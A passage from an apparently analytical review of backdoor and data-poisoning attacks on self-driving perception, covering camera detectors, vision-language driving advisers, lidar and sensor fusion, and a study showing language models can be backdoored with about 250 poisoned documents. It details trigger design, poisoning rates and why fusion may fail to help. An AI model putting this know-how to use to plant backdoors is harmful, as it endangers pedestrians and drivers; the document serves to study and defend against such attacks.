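Zhao and colleagues then used a fixed phone camera to film real people with umbrellas. In six videos with different lighting, viewing angles and distances of up to 17 metres, both attacks succeeded in about 99% of frames on YOLOv3 and YOLOv8. In three more videos with a moving umbrella, average success rates were between 95% and 98%. When the umbrella was present but outside the defined position, the backdoor activated in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, although in one video YOLOv8 classified the person as a stop sign in 11% of such frames.

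A trigger based on the positions of objects works well under changes in light and angle, because the network only has to recognise a person and an umbrella, which it already does well. Zhao and colleagues also examined how the backdoor works inside YOLOv3, which searches for objects on grids of different fineness. The backdoor acted on a coarser grid but not on the finest one, where each cell probably draws on too little of the picture to include both objects. YOLO detectors use the finest grid for small objects, so distant pedestrians may be harder to hide than the people in these videos.

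The nine test videos contain about 17,100 frames, but at 60 frames a second that is less than five minutes of footage, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. Zhao and colleagues give no results for an unpoisoned detector on the same videos. This hardly matters for the attack that makes the detector label people as stop signs, since an ordinary detector would not make that mistake. However, an umbrella can hide a person's head, so an unpoisoned detector might also have missed a few of the people that the poisoned one failed to detect.

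A trigger this common is also hard to keep secret. Any pedestrian under an umbrella could set it off, so the attack endangers many people but can't be aimed at a particular car on a particular day. COCO's standard test of 5,000 pictures did not expose the backdoor, because mAP fell by less than one point. If umbrellas are as common there as in the training set, only about 75 test pictures contained the trigger, too few to affect the average much. A company that tested its detector separately on rainy streets would probably notice that it missed people under umbrellas.

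### A mug anywhere in the picture

An attacker who puts an object at the roadside can't control where it appears in the camera's picture. *DETOUR* measures how much this matters by sliding the trigger across each test picture in steps of 50 pixels and averaging the attack's success rate over all positions. The detector was DETR, which uses a transformer to relate distant parts of a picture to one another.

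When the poisoned pictures all had a simple patch in the top-left corner, the attack that renames every object succeeded 85% of the time with the patch in that corner, but 4% of the time on average across positions in the picture. The success rate of one of the vanishing attacks fell from 97% to 16%. In a preliminary test, a patch that was 50 pixels across in training worked 87% of the time at that size, but less than 10% of the time at 10 pixels.

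The remedy was to photograph a mug from many sides and paste it into the training pictures at varying sizes and positions. Averaged over all positions, the renaming attack then succeeded 83% of the time and the same vanishing attack 91%.

These were digital tests with pasted photographs of the mug, and the attacker had complete control of training. The poisoning rate was 30% for renaming and 70% for vanishing, far more than a supplier could add unnoticed to someone else's data. The mug would also make a poor trigger on a road. In a picture 640 pixels wide, from a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, a mug 10 centimetres across is 50 pixels wide only when it is 1 metre away. At 10 metres, an object would have to be 1 metre across to appear as wide. *DETOUR* notes that any object could replace the mug, but gives no results for a large one.

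### When the output is advice

A vision-language model can describe a scene and recommend an action in the same answer. Its output is a sentence y made of words y₁, y₂ and so on, and the model predicts each word from the picture x, the question q and the words before it:

P(y | x, q) = Π p(yⱼ | x, q, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

A backdoor can therefore leave the pedestrian in the description and change only the few words that name the action.

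In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) built such an attack, called BadVLMDriver. They used an image editor to add a football, balloon, traffic cone, rose or fire hydrant to 3,000 front-camera pictures from nuScenes, a driving dataset. They then had a language model rewrite the normal driving advice to recommend sudden braking or acceleration, leaving the rest unchanged. The attacker supplies the finished model.

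The attack succeeded between 57% and 90% of the time on two general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, when tested on 1,000 other nuScenes pictures with the objects again added by the editor. With a football, LLaVA-1.5 advised sudden braking in 71% of pictures and sudden acceleration in 65%. Without a trigger, the dangerous advice appeared in at most 3.7% of pictures. Ni and colleagues also collected photographs of real objects, including 25 of cones, 25 of footballs and 100 of people holding balloons. LLaVA-1.5 advised accelerating in 92% of the balloon photographs.

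Training a model to give wrong advice only when the trigger is present proved harder than changing a label. When Ni and colleagues used one fixed sentence as the poisoned answer, the model learned to repeat it and gave the dangerous advice for 35% to 83% of ordinary pictures. Rewriting the answer for each scene avoided this. They also had to pair every poisoned picture with the unedited original and its normal answer. Without those pairs, the model gave the dangerous advice for at least 96% of ordinary pictures, which any test would have exposed.

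In the systems that Ni and colleagues consider, a conventional planner turns the model's decision into steering and speed. A planner with its own list of obstacles could block acceleration towards a pedestrian. It would be less likely to block sudden braking, because braking does not look unsafe when the road ahead is empty. Unnecessary braking is therefore more likely to be carried out, although the acceleration results are more alarming. If a single network produced the manoeuvre directly, there would be no written decision to inspect, and only a check on the trajectory could stop an unsafe manoeuvre.

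#### A question in another language

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, split the trigger between the picture and the question. They used an image generator to add graffiti to walls in driving scenes and translated the question, for example from English into Chinese. The backdoor was meant to activate only when both were present. On the larger version of the driving model DriveVLM, they report a 90% success rate and no false activations with 10% of the data poisoned, though their introduction gives 90% as the average over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. The smaller version averaged 87%, with 0.2% false activations.

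Requiring both graffiti and a question in Chinese makes accidental activation less likely, since ordinary graffiti should do nothing while the questions are in English. But it also makes the attack harder to use. In a self-driving car, the developer normally writes the question that the model receives many times a minute, and someone who paints a wall cannot change its language. If the developer always uses Chinese, the language condition is always met, and any similar graffiti might activate the backdoor. The attack is better suited to a system that takes spoken requests from passengers than to one that drives by itself.

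Wang and colleagues also found that the poisoned model did better on most measures for clean inputs, including a 5.49-point gain in BLEU-1, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. They attribute this to a regularising effect of the poisoned examples. BLEU-1 is a poor safety test because an answer can give the opposite advice to the reference and still share most of its words. For example, "Speed up for the pedestrian ahead" shares four of its six words with "Slow down for the pedestrian ahead".

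### From photographs to traffic

Most of the evidence on missed and invented objects comes from everyday photographs, and none of these experiments used a poisoned network to steer a vehicle.

| Study | Training pictures | Test closest to driving | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Everyday photographs | Trigger pasted into photographs | Pictures and labels |
| *Detector Collapse* | Everyday photographs | Real basketball, 1–5 metres away | All of training |
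| Zhao and colleagues | Everyday photographs | Real people, filmed by a fixed camera | Labels only |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Everyday photographs and traffic signs | Real signs, filmed from a moving car | All of training |
| *DETOUR* | Everyday photographs | Mug pasted into photographs | All of training |
| Ni and colleagues | Driving scenes | Still photographs of real objects | All of training |
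| Wang and colleagues | Driving scenes | Graffiti added by an image generator | Fine-tuning data and method |

The moving-car test by Dunnett and colleagues is the closest to real traffic, but it used recorded video and covered only traffic signs. With their added penalty, each detector missed between 60% and 85% of the real signs. These figures may not hold for pedestrians, who turn, bend and walk behind parked cars, whereas signs are flat and rigid.

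Pedestrians in driving pictures are small. Dunnett and colleagues made the trigger a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side and left out any trigger smaller than 4 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide is 40 pixels wide at 12.5 metres, so under that rule no pedestrian farther away could carry a trigger in the training data. A car at 50 km/h covers 12.5 metres in 0.9 seconds and should have started braking earlier. A larger trigger, such as an umbrella or a print covering a whole T-shirt, would work from farther away but be easier to notice.

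Movement blurs the trigger as well. From a car moving at speed v, a pedestrian X metres to the side and Z metres ahead moves across the picture at F·X·v/Z² pixels per second. With the same camera at 50 km/h, someone 3 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead moves about 4 pixels during a 0.01-second exposure, nearly the width of a 5-pixel trigger. When *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* added artificial motion blur to COCO pictures, the share of people hidden fell from 79% with slight blur to 21% with strong blur. Training the backdoor on distorted triggers raised the share under strong blur only to 34%.

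## Whether combining sensors protects the car

A backdoor may stop a car's camera network from detecting a pedestrian whom the lidar still detects. Lidar produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points where its laser pulses hit something, while radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Sensor fusion combines such data with the camera's into one estimate of the surroundings. Engineers combine sensors because each has its own weaknesses. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) note in *Fusion is Not Enough* that researchers also widely regard fusion as a defence against attacks.

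That defence rests on three premises:

1. The sensors fail independently, so they rarely make the same mistake at the same time.
2. A trigger reaches only one of them.
3. The fusion step outvotes the sensor that is wrong.

Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 0.01% of the time. A trigger that hides the pedestrian from the camera 90% of the time raises that rate to 0.9%, as long as it doesn't affect the lidar.

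Combining sensors can protect the car only when more than one of them can perceive the same thing. Lidar and radar do not record colour, so their data seldom reveals that a camera has misread a sign. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists lanes among the things the camera contributes to fusion. Extra sensors therefore help mainly with pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles.

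### Two sensors cannot form a majority

When a camera and a lidar give conflicting results, the car needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose a trigger can make the camera network miss a pedestrian 90% of the time or report a nonexistent one 95% of the time, while the lidar network misses 2% of pedestrians and reports a nonexistent one 1% of the time.

| Rule | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian accepted |
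|---|---|---|
| One sensor's report is enough | 1.8% | 95% |
| Both sensors must agree | 90% | 1% |

Neither rule protects against both missed objects and false detections. The first is safer for pedestrians but can make the car brake needlessly, and the easiest attack on camera detectors was to make them report an object that wasn't there. With a third sensor, a majority vote could correct both errors, provided that the trigger affects only one of the three.

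### Where the data meet

Whether any vote takes place depends on the type of fusion:

- Fusion of raw data joins the sensors' measurements before a network has interpreted them, for example by matching lidar points to camera pixels.
- Fusion of learned features gives each sensor its own first layers, and later layers combine the results.
- Fusion of final detections runs a complete detector for each sensor and then compares their boxes.

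Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, give a typical rule for comparing boxes. The software projects the lidar box into the camera image and accepts a match if

area of overlap / total area covered by the two boxes > τ

where τ is a chosen limit. Two boxes of 100 square pixels that share 80 of them cover 120 in total and score 0.67.

| Type of fusion | Do the sensors fail independently? | Does the trigger stay with one sensor? | Can the others outvote it? |
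|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | No, because one network interprets all the data | Only until the data meet | No, because there are no separate opinions |
| Learned features | Partly, because the later layers and the labels are shared | Only until the features meet | Only if training happens to weight the sensors that way |
| Final detections | Yes, if each detector has its own data and labels | Yes, if only one sensor can perceive it | Yes, if the rule suits the error |

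The premises hold best when a system combines the sensors' final detections, but Cheng and colleagues report that current fusion models mostly combine learned features because this works better. In these models, a clean sensor doesn't reliably compensate for a corrupted one. Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-lidar models and one camera-only model with adversarial patches that altered only the camera images. On average, the patches lowered the detection score of a target object from 0.728 to 0.156, although lidar is normally the more informative sensor for this task. But the effect depends on the model's design. A patch on the road made one fusion model miss nearby objects but did not disrupt another.

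Zhou and colleagues found a similar imbalance in five models that combine a camera with radar. Blurring or distorting the camera images severely reduced performance, while disturbing the radar data did less harm, especially in object detection. They attribute this to how the models rely on dense camera features and filter and weight the sparse radar points. These models therefore compensate less well for a faulty camera than for a faulty radar. Both studies used unpoisoned models, so they test the third premise but not the effect of backdoors.

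Whether combining sensors protects the car depends partly on the trigger. Lidar may barely register a flat paper sticker, but it does register the shape of a traffic cone or an umbrella. An attacker can also target both sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulates an attack that puts a false object into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data, so the two sensors agree. Khan and Hasan edited the data and did not build the equipment to carry out the attack.

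### How fusion can lose a camera trigger

*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to a camera trigger inside a fusion model. It assumed an attacker who can poison the training data but doesn't know the model or control its training.

The attacked models start from the lidar points. They project each point onto a pixel of the camera image, using the same projection that places lane points in a picture, and attach the image features at that pixel to the point. They largely ignore pixels that no lidar point lands on.

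An ordinary image trigger fails for two reasons. First, most of its pixels are lost because they don't coincide with a lidar point. Of the 225 pixels in a 15-by-15 trigger, usually only 25 to 35 did, even when Chaturvedi and colleagues put the trigger where the points were densest. Second, the surviving pixels differ from scene to scene because the lidar points land in slightly different places. A multicoloured trigger therefore gives the model a different set of colours in every training example, with no constant pattern to learn.

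BadFusion addresses the first problem by placing the trigger where the vehicle has the most lidar points. The attacker cannot see the target car's lidar data, so a separate detector estimates this area from a camera image. BadFusion addresses the second problem by using a single-colour trigger, which looks the same whichever pixels survive. When Chaturvedi and colleagues changed a few pixels to other colours, the success rate fell from 95% to 80%, which supports their explanation.

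The researchers poisoned 15% of the training data from KITTI, a public dataset of European road scenes. In one attack, they shrank the labelled boxes around vehicles with the trigger by 75%. The table gives the success rate of this attack.

| Fusion model | Three earlier image-trigger attacks | BadFusion |
|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 39%, 47% and 49% | 95% |
| Focals Conv-F | 5%, 7% and 8% | 91% |
| EPNet | 6%, 92% and 95% | 92% |

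The earlier triggers had almost no effect on Focals Conv-F, which is the best evidence that fusion can protect a car. On EPNet, however, two of them worked about as well as BadFusion. Chaturvedi and colleagues explain that EPNet blends image features from neighbouring pixels, so a trigger can influence the model even if no lidar point falls on the trigger. The protection therefore depends on a detail of how the model aligns camera and lidar data, and other models may lack it.

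The earlier attacks' results on MVX-Net mean little, because any ordinary test would have exposed the poisoned models. Their accuracy on clean data fell from 94% to between 19% and 65%, and they often shrank bounding boxes whether or not the trigger was present.

If the 75% reduction applies to each side of the box, a car 1.8 metres wide appears to be 45 centimetres wide. The real car then extends 67 centimetres beyond the box on each side, so a self-driving car that leaves half a metre of clearance from the box would hit it.

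Chaturvedi and colleagues also made vehicles vanish from MVX-Net's output. They argue that deleting a vehicle's box from the labels gives this kind of model too little to learn from, so they moved the box nearer or farther away instead. The detector's box for the vehicle disappeared 95% of the time with the nearer labels and 90% of the time with the farther ones.

The lidar data in these tests still showed a complete, full-sized vehicle, yet the model responded to the trigger in the camera image. The tests were digital, though, and used only clearly visible cars that an unpoisoned model detects accurately. A real sticker would have to work despite glare, dirt and changes in viewing angle.

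### A sign that reflects laser light

Triggers for lidar also have to overcome the sparseness of the sensor's points. At a distance of Z metres, two laser pulses separated by an angle of δ radians land about Z·δ metres apart. For a hypothetical lidar with steps of 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, the spacing at 30 metres is about 10 by 21 centimetres, so a plate 30 centimetres wide and 20 high returns about three points. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a 2022 attack that therefore used large objects on a vehicle's roof, such as an exercise ball, which people would easily notice.

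*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a trigger that relies on brightness instead of size. Lidar records how much light returns from each point. Polished metal reflects strongly in one direction, so its brightness depends on the viewing angle, while a rough, pale coating scatters light widely and looks bright from most angles. The researchers disguised a coated plate as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window, where the glass returns few points.

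In this dirty-label poisoning attack, the attackers added simulated points from the sign to KITTI's point clouds and shrank or deleted the car's labelled box. They left the camera images unchanged.

They then tested the poisoned models on about 500 real pairs of camera and lidar recordings, which included a vehicle carrying the real sign at various distances and angles. The attack on box size succeeded 90% to 94% of the time on three lidar-only models and 96% of the time on the fusion model, MVX-Net. Earlier lidar attacks, adapted to the same sign, succeeded 34% to 50% of the time on the lidar-only models.

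This is the strongest physical evidence for a backdoor in a fusion model, but the sample was probably much smaller than 500. All four success rates reported for the main comparison on MVX-Net match whole numbers out of 49; for example, 47 of 49 rounds to 96%. The test also used recordings, so no vehicle drove on the model's output.

Paper signs that looked similar to the human eye but lacked the reflective materials still scored 46% to 51%. The large gap between these scores and 96% suggests that the material matters. However, Chaturvedi and colleagues do not say how much a box must shrink to count. If any reduction counts, small random changes would shrink about half of the boxes even if the trigger did nothing. Running an unpoisoned model on the same recordings would have shown how much of the 96% came from the backdoor.

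An extended version, *MOBA* (2025), gives the poisoning rate as 15%. On the fusion model, MVX-Net, the success rate fell to 69% at a poisoning rate of 10% and 65% at 5%. If the paper signs' scores of about 50% represent no effect, the attack was fairly weak at those lower rates. A lidar-only model, VoxelNet, was easier to backdoor, with success rates of 90% and 70%.

The attack that hides vehicles succeeded 95% of the time on VoxelNet but only 58% on MVX-Net. The unaltered camera images may have helped MVX-Net, but the two models differ in other ways. Even on MVX-Net, accuracy on vehicles with the trigger fell by more than 99%, so the remaining bounding boxes were mostly useless.

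The detailed simulation of reflected light may not have contributed much. Giving the simulated points random brightness during training produced a success rate of 92%, or 45 of 49 if the sample size is right, compared with 47 of 49 for the realistic simulation. A fixed brightness produced 80%. As with the basketballs and mud used against cameras, variety in the training examples may matter more than realism.

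### Mirage and the missing control

In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) poisoned lidar data without changing any labels, assuming an attacker who knows nothing about the target model. They adjusted a round cluster of points until a stand-in model detected a car there with high confidence. They then added the cluster to one car in each of 16 training scenes out of 3,260, a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

The labels are correct, as with the faint wave on pictures of 50 km/h signs, and the model can learn to treat the cluster as evidence of a car. In the test, Parsons and Li added the cluster to pedestrians and cyclists. For comparison, they repeated the whole process with a random cluster of the same size. The table gives the results for PointPillars, a lidar-only detector.

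| Cluster | Reported as a car | Vanished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 73% | 26% | 99% |
| Random | 42% | 58% | 100% |

The adjustment made the model more likely to report a car, but it didn't increase the total number of people the model failed to recognise. A random cloud of points disrupted detection just as often.

Both rows come from poisoned models, so they do not show how much the poisoning contributed. Parsons and Li designed the cluster to look like a car to an unpoisoned stand-in model, and it might also fool an unpoisoned PointPillars, which would make it partly an adversarial example. There is some reason to suspect this, since raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 12% in their tests increased the share reported as cars only from 73% to 83%. They could have checked by testing the cluster on the original model.

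Accuracy on clean data also fell by 6.1 points, enough for a careful developer to notice. Parsons and Li attribute the loss to the brief retraining that introduced the poison, because the random cluster caused a loss of 7.7 points. Retraining on clean data alone would have tested that explanation.

All of these tests were digital, and the cluster would be awkward to build. It started as a ball 2 metres across, larger than most pedestrians, and smaller balls rarely made the model report a car. Parsons and Li illustrate a device only about 40 centimetres across, but they present it as a trigger for making the model miss people, so the 73% doesn't apply to it. They also added 1,000 points regardless of distance. The hypothetical lidar above would return that many points from a solid disc 2 metres wide only if the disc were within about 11 metres.

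The attack worked less well on another detector, SECOND. PointPillars compresses each vertical column of space into a single cell, so a dense cluster stands out whatever its shape, whereas SECOND retains more information about height. Even with 10% of the data poisoned and a looser definition of success, SECOND labelled 48% of the people as cars with the adjusted cluster and 57% with the random one. The adjusted cluster did better only when Parsons and Li ignored low-confidence boxes, with 26% against 8%. They had also retuned the cluster for SECOND, which an attacker who doesn't know the model could not do.

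### One label for every sensor

Parsons and Li imagine an attacker who puts a real object on or near cars where data-collection vehicles pass. Both the cameras and the lidar on those vehicles would record the object. That undermines the first premise, because poisoning the data once could affect the models for several sensors.

Datasets such as nuScenes contain camera, lidar and radar recordings of the same moments. If annotators draw one 3D box around a pedestrian, developers can use it as the correct answer for every sensor. If a dishonest annotator deletes the box whenever a pedestrian stands beside a fallen traffic cone, the camera network learns that a person beside such a cone is background, and the lidar network can learn the same thing from the shapes in the point cloud.

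Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the first example, the two sensors missed the same pedestrian 0.01% of the time. If the shared backdoor makes each of them miss the pedestrian 90% of the time, and their remaining errors are independent, both miss 81% of the time. Comparing the final detections doesn't help, since the detectors agree. Adding a third sensor trained on the same labels doesn't help either.

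An attacker could try to backdoor separate camera and lidar detectors with one set of false labels. The attack with people under umbrellas would suit this purpose, because it changes only labels and its trigger has a shape that lidar can measure. This risk is still an inference from how companies prepare data. *BadFusion* added its trigger only to camera images and *MOBA* only to point clouds, so neither tested whether the same false labels can backdoor both detectors.

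Errors in one sensor's training data can also affect a model that uses other sensors. Zhou and colleagues explain that models that estimate distance from camera and radar data learn from lidar measurements, which are treated as the correct answers. Someone who tampers with the lidar data could therefore teach such a model false distances, even if the car itself has no lidar.

Synthetic data can spread poison further. Developers often enlarge a dataset with generated examples, and some researchers have suggested that this dilutes poisoned data, because a generator reproduces the most common features. Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, tested the idea on such data. They removed half of the points from some shapes in one of two classes and trained a classifier either directly on that data or on new shapes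 from a generator that had learned from it. They measured the damage as

100 × (missed shapes after poisoning − missed shapes before) / all test shapes

| Poisoning rate | Trained directly | Trained on generated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

The generator made the damage about three to five times worse. The formula understates the effect because it divides by all 600 test shapes, and only 300 of them belonged to the poisoned class. The 17.6% corresponds to about 106 additional misses, or 35% of that class.

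However, the experiment used computer-designed objects, not road scenes, and its poisoning had no trigger. The poisoning degraded recognition in general, so the experiment does not show that a generator would preserve a backdoor. Lazrag and colleagues also estimate that the chance of disrupting the car's decisions rises from 4% to 13%, but this depends partly on probabilities they assigned by hand.

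### Separate training and braking by rule

A developer can make it less likely that one attack corrupts every sensor's detector by training each detector on different recordings with labels from different suppliers. If an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting each of two suppliers, and the chances are independent, the chance of corrupting both is 0.25%. This benefit disappears if both suppliers use the same subcontractor or start from the same public dataset. Separate labelling is also expensive, and separate detectors lose some of the accuracy gained from joint training.

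The experimental support for this approach is indirect. Focals Conv-F resisted ordinary camera triggers, and hiding a vehicle from MVX-Net was harder than hiding it from VoxelNet. But in both cases the attackers poisoned a single, jointly trained model, so the results are little evidence of how two independent models would perform. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the sensors for consistency and relying less on a sensor that seems unreliable. They based this advice on tests with disturbed inputs and did not test it against a backdoor.

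Emergency braking based on a fixed rule avoids the training data altogether. Radar measures the distance Z to an object and the speed v at which the car approaches it. A simple rule brakes when the time to collision

Z / v

falls below a set limit. At 50 km/h, an obstacle 20 metres ahead is 1.4 seconds away. Braking at 8 metres per second squared stops the car in about 12 metres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect. Nobody can plant a backdoor in this rule by poisoning images, because it has no learned parameters.

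An emergency braking system that uses a fixed rule may still depend on a learned model. Radar has poorer angular resolution than a camera or lidar, so it may not show whether a stationary object is in the car's path or beside it. If the designers require a camera network to confirm the obstacle before the car brakes, a trigger that hides the obstacle from that network also prevents emergency braking. Khan and colleagues list forward-collision warning among the functions that camera perception supports, so a car's emergency functions may not be independent of its cameras.

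None of the backdoor studies above connected a poisoned model to such a brake. In principle, radar braking without camera confirmation should work well against attacks that hide a solid obstacle, because the obstacle still reflects radio waves. It would not stop the car from braking for a pedestrian who isn't there, and it cannot correct a misread stop sign or a shifted lane line when nothing solid is in the way.

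## Whether poisoned data could cause a crash

Poisoned data has already steered a small test vehicle into roadside trees, in the lane-detection runs by Han and colleagues. For it to cause a crash involving a car in ordinary use, five premises must all be true:

1. An attacker can get altered examples into the training data.
2. Those examples survive checking, dilution and retraining, so the released model has the backdoor.
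3. The model recognises the trigger on the road, at the right moment.
4. The error persists through tracking, maps and planning.
5. The car acts on the error before a driver or a backup system corrects it.

If each of the five premises had a 50% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five are true would be about 3% (0.5⁵). Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the evidence is much stronger for some premises than for others.

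### Ways into the training data

Labelling contractors have the most direct access to the data. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, point out that the public driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit the labelling company Scale AI, and that BDD100K used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. An annotator can change labels without breaking into any system, though this isn't evidence that any annotator has done so maliciously.

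Some public image collections are open to a different attack, in which someone buys an expired web domain and changes the images it hosts. This is possible because the curators of web-scale datasets typically keep only a list of links to images, as Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They cite earlier work showing that $10 could buy control of 0.01% of such a dataset. Car companies record most of their own road images, so this matters mainly for the general image-and-text models on which some driving systems build.

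Fleet data is harder to reach. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) suggests that an attacker could compromise the data loggers in a manufacturer's test vehicles or corrupt an outside data supplier. In principle, a car's owner could also poison the data by swerving whenever a certain object is at the roadside, because an end-to-end system is trained to copy the driver's steering. But companies keep only part of what their fleets record. If a company kept one clip in 1,000 at random, the owner would have to upload about 250,000 clips to get 250 into the training set. Software that selects rare events might keep more of the swerves, while a filter for poor driving might discard them.

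Synthetic images are another possible source of poisoned data. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) plants backdoors in image generators, including one trained on German traffic signs. Even when that generator started from ordinary random noise, it produced the attacker's output about 15% of the time if the backdoor used a small trigger and 1% of the time if it used a larger one. A developer using such a generator could add poisoned images to a clean dataset even if no outsider had altered the dataset. The sign recogniser would still have to learn a usable trigger from those images.

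A downloaded model can contain a backdoor. Huang and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images, and found that a popular model the OpenCLIP project had released for anyone to download had learned it. It is not a trigger backdoor in the strict sense, because nobody planted it.

The first premise is therefore quite plausible for public datasets, outside labelling and downloaded models. For a manufacturer's private data, it depends on an insider or a compromised supplier.

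### Poison among honest mistakes

Suppose a company has a million labelled pictures, of which 0.5% have honest labelling errors and 250 are poisoned with wrong labels. An inspector who rechecks 10,000 pictures at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one poisoned picture, but should expect to find only two or three, along with about 50 honest errors. Unless somebody notices that those two or three all contain the same sticker, the company will correct their labels and leave about 247 poisoned pictures in the data.

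Clean-label poisoning would not appear in the list of errors. Dirty-label poisoning might not either, if the dishonest annotator's own firm rechecks the labels.

Retraining is a less predictable obstacle to an attack. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a downloaded sign network, its backdoor weakened but survived. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They found a backdoor could work when the model classified pictures directly but not after someone trained a new classifier on its features. They could not explain the difference. A developer who builds a sign reader on a poisoned model might therefore remove the backdoor without knowing it was there.

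### The number or the share of poisoned examples

If an attack needs 1% of the data, a company with ten million pictures is fairly safe from a single annotator, who would have to alter 100,000 of them. If the attack needs a fixed number of pictures, such as 250, a larger dataset offers no protection.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that the success of an attack on a language model depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked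 at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

In the invented stop-sign example, a million more clean pictures would not have lowered the sticker's weight, which suggests why clean data may not dilute a backdoor. Souly and colleagues propose a related explanation, that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. The attack became less effective when they packed the same number of poisoned examples into fewer steps.

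The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the task, and 250 is not always enough. *SilentCall* (2026) poisoned the data used to fine-tune a language model that operates software tools. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and successful backdoors became common only from about 1,000. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

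The evidence from vision is weaker and partly points the other way. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of 3 million captioned images, or 0.01%, and their backdoor worked 50% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe success at that rate as almost perfect. Carlini and Terzis also tried to make a model misread one particular image without a trigger. They succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned images in a dataset of 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 in a dataset of 15 million. Five times as many poisoned images worked half as often, so a constant number was not enough here, although Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison. The two datasets also differed in content, which may explain some of the gap.

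CLIP also learns differently from a sign detector. Huang and colleagues write that successful attacks on models trained with ordinary labels generally need to poison 1% to 10% of the data, although several attacks on lane detection and small photographs worked with less. Most such experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters, because they poison a dataset of fixed size, so both rise together. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, found that their umbrella attack became reliable at 0.9% of COCO, or about 1,060 pictures. The same applies to *BackdoorVLM* (2025), in which image triggers did poorly at a poisoning rate of 1% but worked consistently on the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 at about 5%.

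A direct test would add the same 100 poisoned road pictures to datasets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million pictures, but none of the driving studies described above did this. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to assume that the figure of 250 applies to cars, or that a very large dataset is safe because the poisoned share is tiny.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this happen slowly in a language model, and the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A car company may therefore gradually remove a backdoor if it keeps training an old model on new clean data, but retraining from scratch on the poisoned archive could bring the backdoor back.

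### Forty-three frames

The third premise depends partly on time. At 50 km/h a car covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 43 frames in that time. Twenty metres is a realistic range for a small trigger, since the fluorescent heart on a traffic sign worked far less often from farther away.

A car does not normally react to a single frame, because its tracker adds an object only after several consecutive detections and drops it only after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists these rules for two driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, and for one research tracker. The times and distances below assume 30 frames a second and a steady 50 km/h.

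| Tracker | Frames to add an object | Frames to drop an object | Time to drop it | Distance covered before the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 3 | 5 | 0.17 s | 2.3 m |
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
| Research tracker | 4 | 40 | 1.33 s | 18.5 m |

To make the car track a pedestrian who isn't there, an attacker needs false detections in only three or four of 43 frames. Hiding a sign that the car is already tracking takes five or six consecutive misses in the first two systems, but 40 in the third. If a trigger hides the sign in 90% of frames, independently each time, a run of six misses within 43 frames is almost certain, while a run of 40 has about a 2% chance. Long runs are probably more common in practice, because neighbouring frames look alike and misses therefore cluster.

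The risk of a crash also depends on braking distance. Hard braking stops a car travelling at 50 km/h in about 12 metres. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, one of the two settings that Wang and colleagues tested, the car needs 28 metres. It would therefore start to slow for a stop sign 8 metres before reaching a trigger that takes effect 20 metres from the sign.

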